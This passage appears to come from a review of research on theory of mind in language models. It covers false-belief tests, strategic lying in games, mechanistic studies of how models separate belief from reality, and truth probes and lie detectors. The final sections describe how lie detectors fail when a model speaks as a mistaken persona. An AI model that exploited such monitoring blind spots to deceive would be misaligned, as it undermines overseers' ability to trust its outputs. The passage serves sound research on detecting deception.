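Most early studies used a few commercial models whose training data outsiders can't inspect, and some of those models are no longer available. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models with public parameters, from five families. The researchers used 12 stories in which one character puts an object in one location and a second character moves it to another. Each story had 16 versions. The first character either watched the move or was away, and the last sentence was either "John thinks the book is in the"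 or "John looks for the book in the". The versions also varied in which location they mentioned first and which they mentioned last, so that a model couldn't succeed just by preferring one position in the text.

They didn't ask the models any questions. For each version, they computed

log odds = log p(first location) − log p(second location),

from the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible next words. A model that tracks John's belief should produce higher log odds when he was away. In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds changed reliably in this direction. The best models gave the right location the higher probability in 74.5 percent of the versions, and the average across all models was 56.4 percent, not far above chance. People got 82.7 percent, so this version of the task isn't trivial for them either.

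Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters. One of the best models, OLMo 2 13B, was a base model, so pretraining alone can produce some sensitivity to what a character knows.

Trott and colleagues then asked whether this sensitivity is large enough to account for the human results. They predicted people's answers from each model's log odds and found that, for all 41 models, adding whether John had seen the move improved the prediction. The gap between people's answers in the two conditions was also much larger than any model's, even though the models had trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

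Both people and models were also more likely to choose the first location, where the object no longer was, after "John thinks" than after "John looks for". "Thinks" does not imply that the belief is true, and a writer who was sure of it might have chosen "knows". Readers can learn this from how people use the word. The size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Statistical patterns in language are therefore enough, in principle, to explain the influence of "thinks", but the patterns these models learned do not fully explain how well people keep track of who saw what.

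This conclusion covers only the immediate predictions of models small enough to run in a university laboratory. Stronger models do better, particularly when they can reason in writing before they answer, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that such reasoning also makes them less sensitive to changes in the tests. They still score below people when the scoring is stricter. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* asks about the same belief in several ways, such as asking what one person believes or asking for a list of everyone who could answer a question, and gives a model credit only if it answers every version correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023. GPT-5.5, the best of the newer models tested, scored 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people. People did about equally well on every version, but the models often got one right and another wrong,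 even though both required the same reasoning. A likely explanation is that the models use shortcuts that work for one wording but not another.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in 2025 that standard tests of theory of mind miss cases where a model correctly predicts what someone else will do but fails to act on the prediction. A player in rock-paper-scissors, for example, may correctly say that her opponent always plays rock and still fail to play paper. Riemer's team calls the ability to predict another's actions literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own actions to that prediction functional theory of mind. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) reports that Riemer's team found models did much worse when they had to use theory of mind in a repeated game.

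Ackerman tested the difference with a game in which the model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. The model reads a description of people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers. At the end, it learns that one player will have to name what is in a container, and that a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before this happens, the model can tell someone what is in a container or ask someone, either of which loses half a point, or it can do nothing and lose no points. If B left before an object was swapped, telling B is worth the half point. If B already has the right answer, telling B wastes it. A model that always tells or never tells succeeds half of the time.

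Ackerman gave the game to 28 models released since May 2024 and to ten people, who did well on every part. When the models had to choose without first writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The best later ones matched people at tracking what other players knew. Ackerman then gave some of the more capable models two easier versions. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The other kept the story but had the models answer a direct question about what a player knew or believed instead of choosing an action.

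| What the model had to work out | Right action, from the story | Right action, from a list of beliefs | Right answer to a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether its own information is out of date | 53% | 92% | 62% |
| Whether its teammate's information is out of date | 89% | 98% | 95% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 97% | 99.7% |

The difference between stating what a teammate believes and acting correctly on that knowledge is clearest in the last row. The models could almost always say what a teammate falsely believed, as in the Sally and Anne test, but they often chose the wrong action in a similar story. They could apply the rules, since they did well when the beliefs were listed for them. Most of the errors came from telling someone the answer when there was no reason to, as if the models had learned to share information whenever anyone needed an answer.

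Some evidence suggests that the successful models did track beliefs. Accuracy fell when Ackerman added events that changed what someone knew or believed, but adding the same number of irrelevant events had little effect on models that answered immediately. A model that relied only on the length or general look of the story would probably not show this pattern.

The first row of the table shows a stranger result, on whether models notice their own ignorance. Suppose the model's character puts a stapler in a bag and leaves the room while another player stays behind. That player may have moved the stapler, so the model should ask its teammate, who knows where it is. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance, even those that easily noticed the same ignorance in a teammate. The game never describes what happens while the model's character is away, so the model has to allow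 for events that the text leaves out. With written reasoning, several recent models matched people. Ackerman notes that children start to recognise this kind of ignorance in themselves only after the age of five.

The game also allows players to lie. A lie leaves the player worse off unless the opponent would otherwise answer correctly, so using lies well requires a model of the opponent's belief. Models that reasoned in writing used lies much better than models that didn't. Because the rules allow lying, this result is evidence about how well models predict the effect of a lie, not about their honesty with users.

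Economic games test functional theory of mind over many rounds. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds. A computer program plays the employer and chooses at the same time whether to inspect. The program is designed to predict the employee's move, so the employee benefits from working out what it will predict. People earned an average of 0.545 points per round and GPT-5 earned 0.533, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 shirked in 95 percent of rounds and earned 0.371, but it earned 0.556 when the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing.

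Those scores could reflect the simpler skill of mixing moves, which makes a player hard to exploit even if the player has no idea what the other side is thinking. Across the groups, players who switched moves more often tended to earn more. This explanation is more plausible because Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned much more when it had to predict the employer's move first, even though its predictions were worse than a coin toss.

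The results of Sohail and colleagues' second game are harder to explain in this way. The game was rock-paper-scissors with meaningless letters in place of the three moves, played against computer opponents with three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 earned more than people against every level and did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. Random play would have broken even on average, so GPT-5 must have found something to exploit. That may have been a regularity in a computer program rather than a belief in a mind, and either would count as "strategic thinking" under the same statistical methods.

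*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) looks for consistency between a model's answers instead of a high score. Someone with a general model of how beliefs and desires cause actions can use it both to predict that Sally will go to the basket because she believes her marble is there, and to infer that belief from seeing her go. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, came close to human judgements in a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one, and its predictions of actions often did not fit its inferences about mental states. The test doesn't require the model to reason like a person, because even an unusual theory of mind should be consistent. The result concerns only one model, and newer ones may be more consistent.

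### "I believe that"

In everyday use, the person with the mistaken belief is often the user. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 15 models could separate what someone believes from what is true. For example, if a user writes that she believes her polling station closes at six, when it closes at ten, and then asks whether she believes it closes at six, the right answer is yes. The models answered correctly 54.4 percent of the time when the false belief was the speaker's own, compared with 80.7 percent when it was a third person's.

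The researchers later gave the 13,000-question test to 24 models. In the resulting journal article, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 percent to 64.4 percent when the speaker's belief was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason before answering, fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that the newer models in the study had 95 percent accuracy on other people's false beliefs but only 62.6 percent on the speaker's own.

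These errors seem to come from a tendency to correct the user instead of acknowledging the user's belief, which Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes. A general inability to represent false beliefs is an unlikely cause, since the same models did well when the belief was someone else's. Post-training might encourage the tendency, because developers want assistants to correct misinformation, and the person they most need to correct is usually the user. Comparing base models with the assistants made from them would help to test that explanation.

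The high scores on third-person beliefs are not very informative either. If a question states that James believes something and then asks whether James believes it, a model can answer correctly by matching the two sentences. To separate belief from knowledge, a model must also grasp that only true things can be known. Someone can believe that the polling station closes at six when it closes at ten, but cannot know it. The journal article finds that most models do not reliably grasp this rule.

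### When the literal words are not enough

Dana might sincerely give a false answer about voting because she holds a false belief. To recognise her lie, a reader needs to infer her goal as well as her beliefs. Several tests measure this ability with remarks whose intended meaning differs from their literal meaning.

If a woman near a closed window tells a friend that it's a bit hot, she is probably asking the friend to open it. Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 was better than people at recognising such hints, GPT-3.5 was about as good, and LLaMA2-70B was worse. GPT-4 also did better than people on a set of stories about misdirection and similar behaviour. Many hints are conventional, so a model may be using a shortcut, having learned that remarks about the temperature often come before someone opens a window.

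Irony is closer to lying, since the speaker says something she doesn't believe, though she wants the listener to notice. The irony test was the only one in Strachan and colleagues' collection that was not publicly available, which makes memorised answers less likely. It also included sincere remarks, so a model could not pass by calling everything ironic. GPT-4 again did better than people. GPT-3.5 recognised every sincere remark but missed some ironic ones, and LLaMA2-70B made mistakes on both.

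The faux pas test uses stories in which a speaker causes offence by mistake. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. Test-takers must say whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't give enough information, and it scored well below people. LLaMA2-70B scored higher than people.

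Both results were misleading. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 gave the right answer every time. It had been able to make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it. However, "didn't know" was the right answer for every story, so a model that always assumed ignorance would also get a perfect score. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that she did, or neither. GPT-4's answers followed these differences, as people's did, and it was unsure in 42 of 90 answers about the neutral version. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the neutral version from the one in which the speaker knew. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. People missed about 16 percent of the real faux pas.

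*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models understand white lies, which are false statements made with a kind motive, often to spare someone's feelings. Language models expanded hand-written stories into conversations in which one person tells a white lie, and people checked the results. The speakers know different things, since a white lie works only if the listener doesn't know the truth. The models tested had to understand the lie and the reason for it, and even the strongest ones available in 2025 did substantially worse than people. A model could do fairly well on simple cases by treating every compliment as a white lie, so tests of this kind also need sincere compliments.

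The faux pas stories come closest to testing whether a model can tell a lie from an honest mistake, because the answer depends on what the speaker knew. They don't test this directly, though, because Lisa does think the curtains are horrible and so says nothing false. A direct test would use the same false statement in two stories that differ only in what the speaker believes. In one, Dana remembers staying home on election day but tells the interviewer that she voted. In the other, she gives the same answer because she has confused this election with an earlier one. A model that calls a false statement a lie whenever it makes the speaker look good would get the first story right and the second one wrong.

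## How a model keeps a person's belief apart from reality

Suppose a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." If the text continues with "Anna thinks the cup is", the next word should be "blue". If it continues with "In fact the cup is", the next word should be "red". The model has to keep track of both colours and use the one that fits the sentence it is completing. A score on a false-belief test shows whether a model can do this but not how, so researchers have traced how information about the two colours moves through the network.

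Each layer of a model contains many attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the model completes "Anna thinks the cup is", it gets all its information from earlier sentences through these heads.

### Oat milk and almond milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of beliefs in the attention heads of Mistral-7B, a small language model. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The researchers gave the model the story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They trained two probes on each head, one to predict whether the statement was true and one to predict whether Noor would believe it.

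Many heads contained enough information to tell whether the statement was true. Most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but a small group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80 percent accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether this information affected the model's answers by steering the heads while it answered questions about what characters believed. Without steering, the model was right 95 percent of the time when the character had seen the change and 33 percent of the time when she had missed it. When they pushed the heads' activity in the direction that marks a statement as false but believed by the character, accuracy on false beliefs rose to 66 percent, while accuracy on true beliefs fell to 85 percent. Pushing it in random directions had almost no effect. Steering in the original direction also improved answers about what a character would do next, but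 by less.

Steering worked less well in a second model, DeepSeek-7B. It raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47 to 74 percent but lowered accuracy on true ones from 73 to 63 percent. The share of scenarios in which the model got both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 percent. Making the model favour the outdated answer in every story would have much the same effect. Even in Mistral, steering doesn't show how the model works out what Noor believes.

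### Looking back

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs more of the computation, mainly in Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta. The paper's stories have two characters, who each fill an opaque container. For example, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the jar contains.

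According to Prakash and colleagues, the model labels each person, container and drink by order of appearance, so Carla is the second person and coffee the second drink. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels of the person and container that go with this drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model carries their labels to the end of the question and matches them against the labels stored at each drink. This match retrieves coffee's label, "second drink", and another match uses that label to fetch the word itself, much as a library reader finds a book's shelf mark in the catalogue and then uses it to find the book. Prakash and colleagues call each of these matches a lookback.

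They tested their account by patching. They wrote another story with the people and containers in the opposite order and with new drinks, so that the answer to the same question was tea, the first drink mentioned. They then copied the activity at the final token from this story into the original, where the answer was coffee. When they copied it from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea", because it had already fetched the word by then. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", as their account predicted, although that was wrong in both stories. The copied activity apparently stood for "the first drink", which was beer in the original story. A model that simply carried the answer forward from the start would not have answered "beer".

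Another lookback tracks what characters can see. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model gives that sentence its own label. When a question concerns Bob, the model uses the label to retrieve something about Carla. Researchers took the model's activity at the visibility sentence and the question from a story in which Bob can see Carla, and copied it into another story. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Because each story had only two characters, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what the model retrieves, but the results are consistent with it retrieving Carla's label.

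Apart from the visibility step, little of this is specific to minds, because the model would need the same labels to answer what Carla put in the cup. The characters in these basic stories are also either right about a drink or ignorant of it, so the model never has to track a false belief that conflicts with the facts. But the researchers found that the mechanism generalised to the collection that includes Noor's story, where characters can be wrong.

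### A slot for the colour and a switch for the question

The example of Anna's cup adds the missing conflict between belief and reality. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used a more precise form of patching than copying a token's whole activity. They used a computer search to find a small set of directions in the activity, chosen so that copying only the part along those directions changes the answer in the intended way, while everything else in the run stays as it was.

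Suppose the model reads in one run that Anna believes the cup is blue, and in another that she believes it is red. Copying a small part of the model's internal activity from the red run into the blue run makes the model answer "red" when asked what Anna thinks. The researchers call this part the value slot because it holds the colour.

The slot holds a colour without recording whether it is the cup's real colour or the one Anna believes it to be. Swapping the contents of a slot found using only questions about beliefs also changed answers about the real cup, with 89 to 95 percent of the effect it had on answers about beliefs. Swapping a random slice had an effect of about 3 percent. In OLMo-2-7B, one of the three model families tested, a slot found using questions about reality had 85 percent as much effect on answers about beliefs as on answers about reality. Results were similar with materials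 instead of colours.

A probe on the same words could still distinguish, without error, colours in the sentence about belief from colours in the sentence about reality. The information is present at the colour word, but not in the part that the swap moves. With only the probe, a researcher would have had good reason to look for the separation in the wrong place.

Steele and colleagues found that activity at the end of a question can switch a model's answer from reality to a person's belief. In their example, Anna believes that a red cup is blue. The unfinished sentence "The cup is" could be about the real colour or the one Anna believes, and the models usually complete it with "red". The researchers took a slice of activity from an unrelated text in which someone believes that a different object has a different colour, for example that a bowl is green, and copied it into the end of "The cup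 is". If the slice carried a colour, the model would now answer "green". It answered "blue" every time, so the slice had switched the question to Anna's belief without transferring a colour.

The researchers call this switch a router. A router for reality has the opposite effect and makes the model complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "red". The two routers are largely separate directions rather than two settings of one switch. When the researchers used either router for the other's job, it had less than 30 percent of its normal effect. They had set that threshold before testing two of the three model families.

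The search could also find a direction that changes answers when set artificially but plays no part in normal processing. To check, the researchers removed the routers from ordinary runs without copying anything in. In OLMo-2, accuracy fell from 96 percent to zero on beliefs and from 100 percent to 2 percent on facts. Removing a random slice of the same size made almost no difference. The model therefore seems to rely on the routers when it answers.

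### Beliefs the text leaves out

Writers often leave readers to infer what a character believes. In another of the researchers' stories, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna painting. The model should infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. Steele and colleagues call this a derived belief, as opposed to an asserted belief, which the text states.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, changing which painter Carol had seen changed the answer in 99 percent of cases. Adding a remark about what someone could see almost never changed an asserted belief. Asserted and derived beliefs still end up in much the same slot. In base models, a slice trained on one kind of belief had 74 to 97 percent of its usual effect on the other. In the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B, a slice trained on asserted beliefs had only 47 percent of its usual effect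 on derived ones, perhaps because post-training had strengthened the inference step. The researchers think a lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues describe puts a derived belief in the slot, but they haven't traced that step inside the network.

People also revise their beliefs, so the researchers tried combining the two routes in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model whose internal activity they couldn't examine. The text stated a character's belief about an object's colour, and then someone repainted the object. The model gave the new colour 91 percent of the time when the character saw the repainting, and kept the stated colour 84 percent of the time when the character didn't. Always repeating the last colour mentioned would not produce this difference.

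The ability to infer a belief from what someone saw appeared between three and seven billion parameters. The smaller models, from three families, failed in different ways; Pythia-2.8B, for example, relied on which colour came last. Three models with about seven billion parameters solved the task in both orders, although only the Qwen family was tested at both sizes. Part of this jump depends on how the researchers prompted the models. With four worked examples, a three-billion-parameter model reached 87 percent accuracy whichever painter acted first. But examples did not help it separate a belief from a conflicting fact, and it learned to rely on the order of the sentences. The larger model reached 95 percent on that task with the same help.

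The researchers also tested second-order beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks when Ben believes the cup is blue and Anna knows it is red. The assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B used the same slot for second-order beliefs as for ordinary ones, while a 14-billion-parameter base model had a separate router for them. Each finding comes from a single model, so it isn't clear how widely either applies.

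### Outdated photographs and copied lists

Anna's belief is out of date, like an old photograph. If someone photographs a blue cup and then paints the cup red, the photograph still shows a blue cup. Because a photograph has no mind, Deborah Zaitchik used this comparison with children in 1990 to separate understanding beliefs from the more general skill of keeping track of an outdated representation.

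*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) makes the same comparison inside models. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the photograph version, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. A third version uses Python code. After `b = a.copy()`, b is a separate copy of the list a, so a later change to a leaves b out of date. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so the change affects both. In each case, the answer depends on whether the representation still matches what it came from.

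The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads. They copied the output of one head at a time from one prompt into another and computed a score,

s = (z_new − z_old) after copying − (z_new − z_old) before copying.

Here z is a logit, the raw score that the model gives an answer before converting scores into probabilities. The old answer is the correct one for the prompt, and the new answer is the one the copied output should produce if the head carries the relevant information. A large positive s means the head pushes the model towards the new answer.

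The researchers compared three kinds of prompt pair. In the first, Alice's belief was up to date in one story and outdated in the other, but they chose locations that kept the correct answer the same. Copying mattered most for heads in layers 29 to 35, which they call divergence heads. In the second, the belief's status stayed the same but the answer changed, and copying mattered most in layers 36 to 46, where retrieval heads fetch the answer. In the third, both changed.

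If the model first checks whether a belief is out of date and then fetches a location, the scores from the pairs with one change should add up to the scores from the pairs with both. They very nearly do, with a correlation of r = 0.98 between the sum and the double-change scores across all 1,920 heads. The correlation was 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. Google's Gemma-2-27B had a similar pattern, with r = 0.99 for the sum.

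The divergence scores in the belief stories also correlated with those for photographs (r = 0.76) and, more strongly, with those for Python (r = 0.87). To test whether the heads carry the same signal in all three tasks, Sahin and colleagues steered 22 divergence heads with directions taken from each task. In the belief stories, a direction from photographs shifted the difference between the two answers' logits by 23.2, compared with 20.9 for a direction from other belief stories and 15.6 for one from Python. A shift of 20.9 changes the odds between the outdated and current answers by a factor of more than a billion. The table gives each effect as a share of the effect of the task's own direction.

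| Source of the direction | Effect on belief stories | Effect on photograph stories | Effect on Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stories | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photograph stories | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python | 75% | 23% | 100% |

Directions from every source strongly affect beliefs, but a direction from Python has little effect on photographs, and directions from the stories have only a moderate effect on Python. The heads seem to share only part of a signal across tasks.

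In the stories, an outdated belief always corresponded to the location mentioned first, so the heads might simply have distinguished "first" from "second" instead of "outdated" from "current". The Python prompts made it possible to test this. When both prompts in a pair had the correct answer at the same position, the divergence heads still changed the model's preference by about as much as in pairs not matched for position.

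Another experiment tested how the signal affects the model's answer. The researchers calculated the average difference in activity between false-belief and true-belief stories just before most of the retrieval heads. When they added this difference to stories in which the character was right, these heads took more information from the old location than from the current one, but the model gave the old location in only 31 percent of them. When the researchers subtracted the difference from false-belief stories, the model switched to the current location in only 5 percent. The signal contributes to the answer, but other parts of the network can evidently keep the answer from changing.

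### Special or general machinery

These results may mean that models have no special faculty for minds. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) provide more evidence for this in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They tested whether a router trained on one kind of context works on others, such as a painting, yesterday, or "if things were different". On a scale from 0 for a random slice to 1 for full control, the average transfer between kinds was 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71 in three models with about three billion parameters each. In the models, belief was no further from hypothetical situations than other kinds of context were. Linguists, by contrast, treat belief as a special case because replacing one name with another for the same thing can make a sentence about someone's belief false.

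Some evidence suggests that a model uses different parts to report a person's belief and to report reality. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that designs and runs experiments on other models. In one experiment, a model reads that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey, and must complete either "James thinks the final is held in" or "In reality, the final is held in". Disabling one attention head in Pythia-1B reduced accuracy on what James thinks from 86 to 34 percent. Accuracy on reality stayed at 71 percent, and the model predicted ordinary text nearly as well as before. Disabling three other heads reduced accuracy on reality from 78 to 21 percent, and the model then got every question about James right. The system found comparable heads for reporting beliefs in two other model families.

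This experiment shows that different heads help report what someone believes and what is true, but not that any of them works only on beliefs. James's belief is already in the text, so a head that repeats a claim from the text would have the same effect, whoever or whatever made the claim. The experiment needed a control in which a brochure or photograph showed the final in Los Angeles, and it had none. Sahin and colleagues' comparison includes such a control, so it is stronger evidence on this question. Their search may still have missed a belief-specific part, and they acknowledge that finding shared machinery does not rule out a circuit specific to beliefs.

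The other reading is that general-purpose parts can combine into a working model of belief. An accountant can keep track of a client's money using the same arithmetic that works for apples. Yetman's conditions for representation don't require a model to use an internal state for only one purpose. By this standard, the fact that Anna's belief shares a slot with the real cup doesn't count against the claim that the model represents her belief.

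The stronger doubt is whether the shared parts are enough. Most of the tests offer only two candidate answers, the real colour or location and one alternative. A model could pass them with a signal that means only "use the other one". That signal would not be enough if Alice thought the truck was on Elm Avenue and Bob thought it was on a third street, since both beliefs would be wrong in different ways. Sahin and colleagues name this as the next case to test.

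There are already signs that models can do more than mark a belief as "not reality". The labels that Prakash and colleagues found distinguish one character from another. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal determines whether the model uses a stored or a current value, and that a lookback then fetches it. Such a signal alone couldn't separate what Alice believes from what she used to believe. In their study of many contexts, Steele and colleagues found a separate router for each of these beliefs, even though both used the same slot. Neither router had any effect when substituted for the other.

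Models develop much of this machinery while learning to predict text. Wang and colleagues tested saved copies of Pythia-1B from throughout its pretraining. The model could report a character's belief well by step 2,000, but its ability to ignore that belief and state the fact grew more slowly over the remaining 141,000 steps. Steele and colleagues found the slot and the routers in base models, and the slot in an assistant model closely matched the one in its base version. These findings support Andreas's claim that predicting text leads models to form partial representations of the beliefs of the people in it.

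There is more evidence for dedicated machinery in humans. Brain scans have repeatedly found that the right temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain's right side, responds more to stories about false beliefs than to similar stories about outdated photographs or maps. Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher published an influential version of this finding in 2003. It remains open to dispute, and in 2011 Alicia Callejas and colleagues asked whether the comparison tests theory of mind or working memory. According to Sahin and colleagues' review, activity in this region reflects what someone believes but not whether the belief is true. The divergence heads do roughly the reverse, so they are a poor counterpart to the region, and a model may solve the task differently from a person.

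### From colours to motives

The evidence comes from open models, since tracing a model's internal activity requires access to its network. Most have between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, although Prakash and colleagues also found lookbacks in one with 405 billion. Outsiders can't run these experiments on the strongest commercial models, which may separate belief from reality in other ways.

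The stories are also short and repetitive. Sahin and colleagues used three story templates, and Steele and colleagues' colour experiments used a handful of colours and names. Models that solve these stories can fail when the events are less regular. GPT-4o was right 9 percent of the time on stories that Melanie Sclar and colleagues generated to be difficult. Nobody has yet checked whether the divergence heads stop working in those harder stories or something else goes wrong.

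The larger problem is that knowing what a person believes isn't always enough to predict what she will say. If Dana mistakenly believes she voted, a model can predict her answer with a router that selects between her belief and the facts. If she is lying, her belief matches the facts, so selecting either one gives the wrong prediction. The model would also need to represent what she wants the interviewer to think, and have a reason to select that instead.

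In the main experiments, no one believes one thing and says another, so it remains open whether a model would keep the two apart. In Steele and colleagues' study of many contexts, belief and reported speech belonged to the same group, and the model's activity marked contexts within a group much more similarly than contexts from different groups. Treating belief and speech alike is a reasonable simplification for ordinary text, where people mostly say what they believe, but it could make liars harder for the model to follow.

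## What happens to the truth when a model speaks as a mistaken person

A language model told to play a staunch flat-earther will say the Earth is flat, though as an assistant it says the Earth is round. In the stories about Anna's cup, the model described someone else's mistake, and separate routers selected her belief or the facts. The flat-earther speaks in the first person, and the text may never mention that the Earth is round, so any trace of that fact in the model's activity has to come from its training. Researchers look for such traces with truth directions.

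### Finding a truth direction

Researchers start with statements they can confidently label, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa". They run each one through the model and record its activity h in one layer, usually at the last token, because only there can the activity reflect the whole sentence. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

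p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weights w give the truth direction. To check that the probe hasn't just learned about cities, researchers test it on a different topic.

A direction can pass that check without representing truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on statements about subjects such as animals and inventions. The probes classified scientific statements as true or false with over 80 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 40 percent, worse than guessing, on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes had learned something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences. Researchers now often train probes on both affirmative and negated statements.

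Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions learned from single statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a falsehood, but poorly when small talk followed it. Adding a final request to consider whether the conversation contained a lie helped a great deal. A request to count the conversation's letters also helped, though less, so part of the problem was that the conversations ended in different ways. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even irrelevant context can move a statement along the truth direction.

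### Alice's opinion

People can't label statements whose truth they don't know, so some researchers have tried to find truth without labels. The best-known method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each question twice, once with the answer yes (x⁺) and once with the answer no (x⁻). It then trains a probe p to minimise

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term is zero when one of the probabilities is 0, so it discourages the probe from giving every answer a probability of one half.

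Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this formula perfectly. Suppose Alice has an opinion on every question. A probe makes both terms zero if it sets p(x⁺) to 1 and p(x⁻) to 0 when Alice says yes, and does the reverse when she says no, however often she is wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues gave a model film reviews and randomly added either that Alice thought the review was positive or that she thought it was negative. Probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was actually positive or negative. In a subtler version, Alice classified example texts correctly unless they were about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search gave Alice's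 wrong answer. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

Probes trained with correct labels still worked well, so the model's activity contained the right answer, but something else was more prominent, though not necessarily Alice's belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe in the film experiment could have succeeded by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the text.

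### Fifteen mistaken characters

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes trained with labels still work when the model speaks as a mistaken person. They asked three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who would get it wrong, for a total of 8,916 answers.

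Five of the 15 characters are types of people alive today, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five come from fictional or alternative worlds, including a Harry Potter wizard and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The other five, such as a medieval physician, hold outdated scientific beliefs. The prompts named the character but didn't say what to answer. The researchers kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly as the character, so the models could clearly produce the right answer.

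Von Klinski and colleagues count the characters' false answers as lies because those answers contradict what the assistant says by default. Under the traditional definition, a flat-earther who says the Earth is flat is not lying, because he believes it. The researchers chose their definition for safety reasons, since the user reads the same falsehood whether or not the character believes it.

They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher truth score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks false answers above true ones scores 0. They tested eight earlier probes, a version of one of them adapted to chat, and a new probe of their own. The table gives the results for Llama. The first two columns of scores are averages over the 15 characters.

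| What the probe was trained on | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the character's prompt | Likelihood test | Persona belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
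| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Scenes in which a character has a reason to deceive or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
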